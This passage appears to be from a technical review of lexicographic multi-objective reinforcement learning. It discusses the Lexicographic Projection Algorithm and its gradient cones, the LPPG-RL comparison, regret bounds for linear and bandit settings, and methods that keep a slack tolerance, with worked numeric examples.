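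### Projecting gradients onto cones

Tercan and Prabhu propose a method for fixed thresholds, the Lexicographic Projection Algorithm (LPA). It also adjusts the policy directly, so it doesn't depend on the Bellman equation, which can't represent a threshold on total return. For each update, LPA does the following:

1. Find the most important objective that is still below its threshold. If all thresholds are met, take the last objective.
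2. Compute the gradient of that objective.
3. Adjust this direction so that it doesn't reduce any more important objective.
4. Take a small step in the adjusted direction, or stop if no suitable direction exists.

An earlier method by Uchibe and Doya handles the third step by removing the part of the gradient that points against a higher objective. The resulting direction is at worst perpendicular to the higher objective's gradient, so an infinitely small step would not lower that objective, but a finite step can. For example, if the higher objective is −x² − y² and the parameters are (1, 0), a perpendicular step of length 0.1 leads to (1, 0.1) and lowers the objective from −1 to −1.01.

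LPA therefore allows only directions within 90° − Δ of the higher objective's gradient, which together form a cone. (The angle Δ is unrelated to the slack δ.) With Δ = 10°, the same step of 0.1 raises the value from −1 to about −0.975. If the lower objective's gradient lies outside the cone, LPA replaces it with the nearest direction inside. A larger Δ protects the higher objective better but leaves less room to improve the lower one. With two objectives and Δ = 10°, LPA stops when the gradients are more than 160° apart.

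With several higher-priority objectives, LPA projects onto one cone after another and then checks the result against all the cones. A later projection can push the direction out of an earlier cone, so LPA may stop even though a suitable direction exists.

Tercan and Prabhu prove that each small enough step raises the current objective without lowering any of the more important ones, until no safe enough improvement remains. The proof assumes that every objective is a smooth and concave function of the parameters, meaning that its graph never curves upwards. Returns often violate this assumption. For example, if an agent takes the right action with probability θ and gets a reward of 1 only if it does so twice in a row, its expected return is θ², which curves upwards. The proof also assumes exact gradients, but a learning agent has to estimate them.

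### Using the room above a threshold

The guarantee also creates a problem, because it protects the current value of a higher objective and not just its threshold. In the running example, any gain on the second objective lowers the first, so the two gradients point in opposite directions. Suppose τ is 9 and the agent starts by choosing among a, b and c with equal probability. Its average is (9.2, 2), which meets the threshold, so LPA turns to the second objective, finds no safe direction, and stops. If the agent had started by choosing a with probability 0.9 and b with probability 0.1, it would have stopped at (9.92, 1.1). LPA never uses the tolerance, and its outcome depends on the starting point.

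Tercan and Prabhu fix this with an optional rule that ignores the cone of any objective that exceeds its threshold by more than a chosen buffer. With a buffer of zero, both starting points lead to about (9, 2.25), the best mixture that meets the threshold. If a step takes the first objective below 9, LPA goes back to improving it. This version matches the designer's preference, but the proof can't apply to it because the rule is meant to let higher-priority objectives fall.

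### Mazes and a fruit tree

To use LPA for reinforcement learning, Tercan and Prabhu combined it with REINFORCE, a simple policy-gradient method. After each episode, the agent computes a gradient for every objective and compares that episode's returns with the thresholds. One lucky episode can therefore make an objective look satisfied when its average return is below the threshold.

They chose two maze tasks that thresholded lexicographic Q-learning (TLQ) can't solve reliably, because it ignores past rewards in the first and can wait beside the goal forever in the second:

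| Task | First objective | Second objective | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path-cost maze | avoid penalties along the way, with a reward of 1 at the end | take few steps | 7 of 10 |
| Goal maze | reach the goal | avoid penalties | 4 of 10 |

A run counted as successful if its policy met the requirements in 90 of 100 episodes. The runs differed only in their random seeds. In the goal maze, each run trained for 4,000 episodes.

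These results show that a policy-gradient method can find policies that TLQ misses, but not that it does so dependably. With ten runs per maze, the 95% confidence intervals for the success rate are about 35% to 93% in the path-cost maze and about 12% to 74% in the goal maze. A designer can train several agents and keep one that works, but this takes a lot of computation on larger tasks.

The third test used the binary fruit tree on which TLQ had failed. With a suitable Δ, LPA learned to reach the desired fruit among the tree's 32. It failed with Δ = 0, which corresponds to the earlier method without cones, so the cones do matter on this task. But the results are averages over only three seeds and depend heavily on Δ. The task is also small enough to solve by checking all 32 fruits.

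Tercan and Prabhu expect that more stable policy-gradient methods would improve the results. They don't compare LPA with methods for constrained MDPs or with an agent that adds past rewards to its state, although either could handle these small tasks.

### A test by the developers of another method

*LPPG-RL* further tests both approaches and proposes its own algorithm, which searches for the direction closest to a lower objective's gradient that doesn't reduce any higher objective. Unlike LPA, it handles all the higher objectives together, using repeated projections that converge to this direction. It also trains on a randomly chosen number of the top objectives at each update, so that the agent doesn't settle for a low-priority objective before it has learned the higher ones.

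The test task is a square map with an obstacle between the start and the goal. The agent should stay on the map, avoid the obstacle and reach the goal, in that order of priority. After a million training steps with each of ten seeds, LPA and LPPO scored higher than the new algorithm on reaching the goal but failed to avoid the obstacle. In a version with two goals, LPA got stuck on the third objective and LPPO again failed to avoid the obstacle. The new algorithm completed all the tasks in the right order.

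*LPPG-RL* suggests that LPA failed because thresholds are difficult to choose without prior knowledge, and that LPPO failed because it is sensitive to how the Lagrange multipliers are set. Both explanations are plausible, but if they are right, more careful tuning might have changed the ranking. The new algorithm needs no thresholds because its permitted loss is zero by default. It therefore follows a strict order and is open to the same objection as the algorithms of Skalse and colleagues.

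### Confidence widths and regret

Convergence proofs describe the final policy but not how much the agent loses while learning. This loss, called regret, is the total amount by which the agent's results on each objective fall short of a strictly optimal policy's. In *Multi-objective Linear Reinforcement Learning with Lexicographic Rewards*, Xue, Bu and colleagues (2025) give what they describe as the first regret guarantee for multi-objective reinforcement learning.

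Their algorithm assumes that rewards and transition probabilities are linear functions of d known features. Each Q-value estimate has a confidence width c, meaning that the true value probably lies within c of the estimate. In each state, the agent starts with all actions and a loose limit on uncertainty. If some remaining action is more uncertain than the limit, the agent takes it to learn more. Otherwise it filters the actions, halves the limit and repeats. Once every remaining action is certain enough, the agent filters one last time and picks at random from the actions left.

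A filter that allows only for estimation error can discard the best action. Xue and colleagues illustrate this with three value vectors, here called p = (5, 5, 5), q = (1, 5, 5) and r = (4, 10, 1). The strict order picks p. Early in learning, the agent may not be able to tell 4 from 5, so the first filter drops only q. The second filter then drops p because 5 is much worse than 10. Later data can't correct the mistake within that decision, because p is no longer a candidate.

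To prevent this, the algorithm widens its filter for lower objectives, using a number λ that limits how favourable a trade can be. An action may beat the optimal one on an objective by at most λ times its largest loss on a higher objective. The widths follow in three steps:

1. On the first objective, the optimal action can appear at most 2c worse than the best, so the filter keeps every action within 2c.
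2. Any action that survives may truly be up to 4c worse than the optimal one on the first objective. It can therefore be up to 4λc better on the second.
3. Adding 2c for errors in the second estimates, the second filter has to keep every action within (2 + 4λ)c.

For the third objective, the same reasoning gives a slack of (2 + 4λ + 4λ²)c. In the example, r gives up 1 to gain 5, so λ is 5 and the second filter allows a gap of 22c. If c is 0.5, the allowed gap is 11, and p survives. When c falls below 0.25, the first filter is sure to remove r. As uncertainty falls, the slack shrinks toward zero, leaving the strict order.

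The regret on objective i grows at most in proportion to

(1 + λ + … + λ^(i−1)) · d · H² · √K,

apart from logarithmic factors, where H is the number of steps per episode and K is the number of episodes. Four times as many episodes at most double the total regret, so the average loss per episode halves. The first objective pays no penalty for λ, while each lower one has a weaker guarantee.

The bound is weakest in the cases where a designer would want slack. In the running example, λ is 1.25, because b and c gain 1.25 on the second objective for every unit they lose on the first. But if the choice is between (10, 0) and (9.999, 1000), λ is at least a million. The agent must also know a valid λ in advance, and the reinforcement-learning version assumes that the limit holds for a set of surrogate Q-values at every step. Whether similar bounds hold without this assumption is an open question.

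Even for the first objective, the bound takes a long time to become informative. The 3×3 maze has 36 state-action pairs. With one feature per pair, ten-step episodes, and rewards between 0 and 1, the formula drops below the largest possible regret only after about 130,000 episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms. The agent may learn much faster, but the paper's main text contains no experiments that test this. If the linear model is slightly wrong, the bound gains a term proportional to K, so the average loss may not fall to zero.

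### Bandits and a weighted sum that gives the same answer

A bandit problem is a simpler setting where the agent repeatedly faces the same kind of choice and its actions don't affect later states. In *Efficient Online Lexicographic Generalized Low-Rank Matrix Bandits*, Xue, Cheng and colleagues (2026) study bandits whose actions are matrices, such as combinations of a flight and a hotel. They assume that a small number of hidden factors, r, determines the rewards. The agent first explores to estimate these factors. It then repeatedly tries the action it is most uncertain about, applies filters with the widths derived above, and permanently drops the actions they reject.

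With m objectives, matrices of size d₁ × d₂ and T rounds, the regret on objective i grows at most in proportion to (1 + λ + … + λ^(i−1)) · √m · (d₁ + d₂) · r · √T, ignoring logarithmic factors. Assuming few hidden factors makes the bound depend on d₁ + d₂ rather than on the much larger product d₁d₂.

The paper also tests a version that replaces the filters with a weighted sum. Each objective gets 1 + λ times the weight of the next one down. In the running example, the weights are 2.25 and 1, so a scores 23.5, b scores 22.7 and c scores 21.9. The weighted sum picks a, as the strict order does. The two agree in general because λ limits how much a lower objective can gain from a loss on a higher one. An agent that knows λ therefore doesn't need a lexicographic comparison to find the strictly optimal action.

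The filters have a better theoretical bound, but the experiments don't confirm an advantage. Over 10,000 rounds with three objectives, averaged over ten trials, the weighted sum had the lowest regret on the second and third objectives. The filtering algorithm took 4 seconds instead of 228 because it updates its estimates with only the latest observation, whereas the weighted-sum version goes through all past data each time. A weighted sum with the faster updates would have been a more informative comparison.

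### Recent methods that keep a positive tolerance

A few methods from 2025 and 2026 allow a slack that doesn't vanish. Alcaraz clearly intends his slack on norm violations as a preference and leaves its size to an expert. His method is a slack filter, so it remains menu-dependent.

The planning algorithm in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Stochastic Shortest Path with Mixed Max-Sum Costs* allows a small slack because several actions are often optimal or nearly so. Here the slack mainly keeps negligible differences from determining which action is chosen. It applies at each step, so with a slack of 0.01, losses can add up to as much as 0.2 over 20 steps.

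*LPPG-RL* permits no loss on higher-priority objectives by default, but lets the designer allow a small one. The algorithm measures this loss from the current policy, not from the best one found, and allows it again at every update. With a learning rate of 0.001 and a permitted loss of 0.1, each update can lower a higher-priority objective by about 0.0001. Over 10,000 updates that adds up to 1, unless other updates reverse some of it. The drift resembles that of the pairwise slack rule, except that it happens during training, as each policy replaces one that was only slightly better on the first objective.
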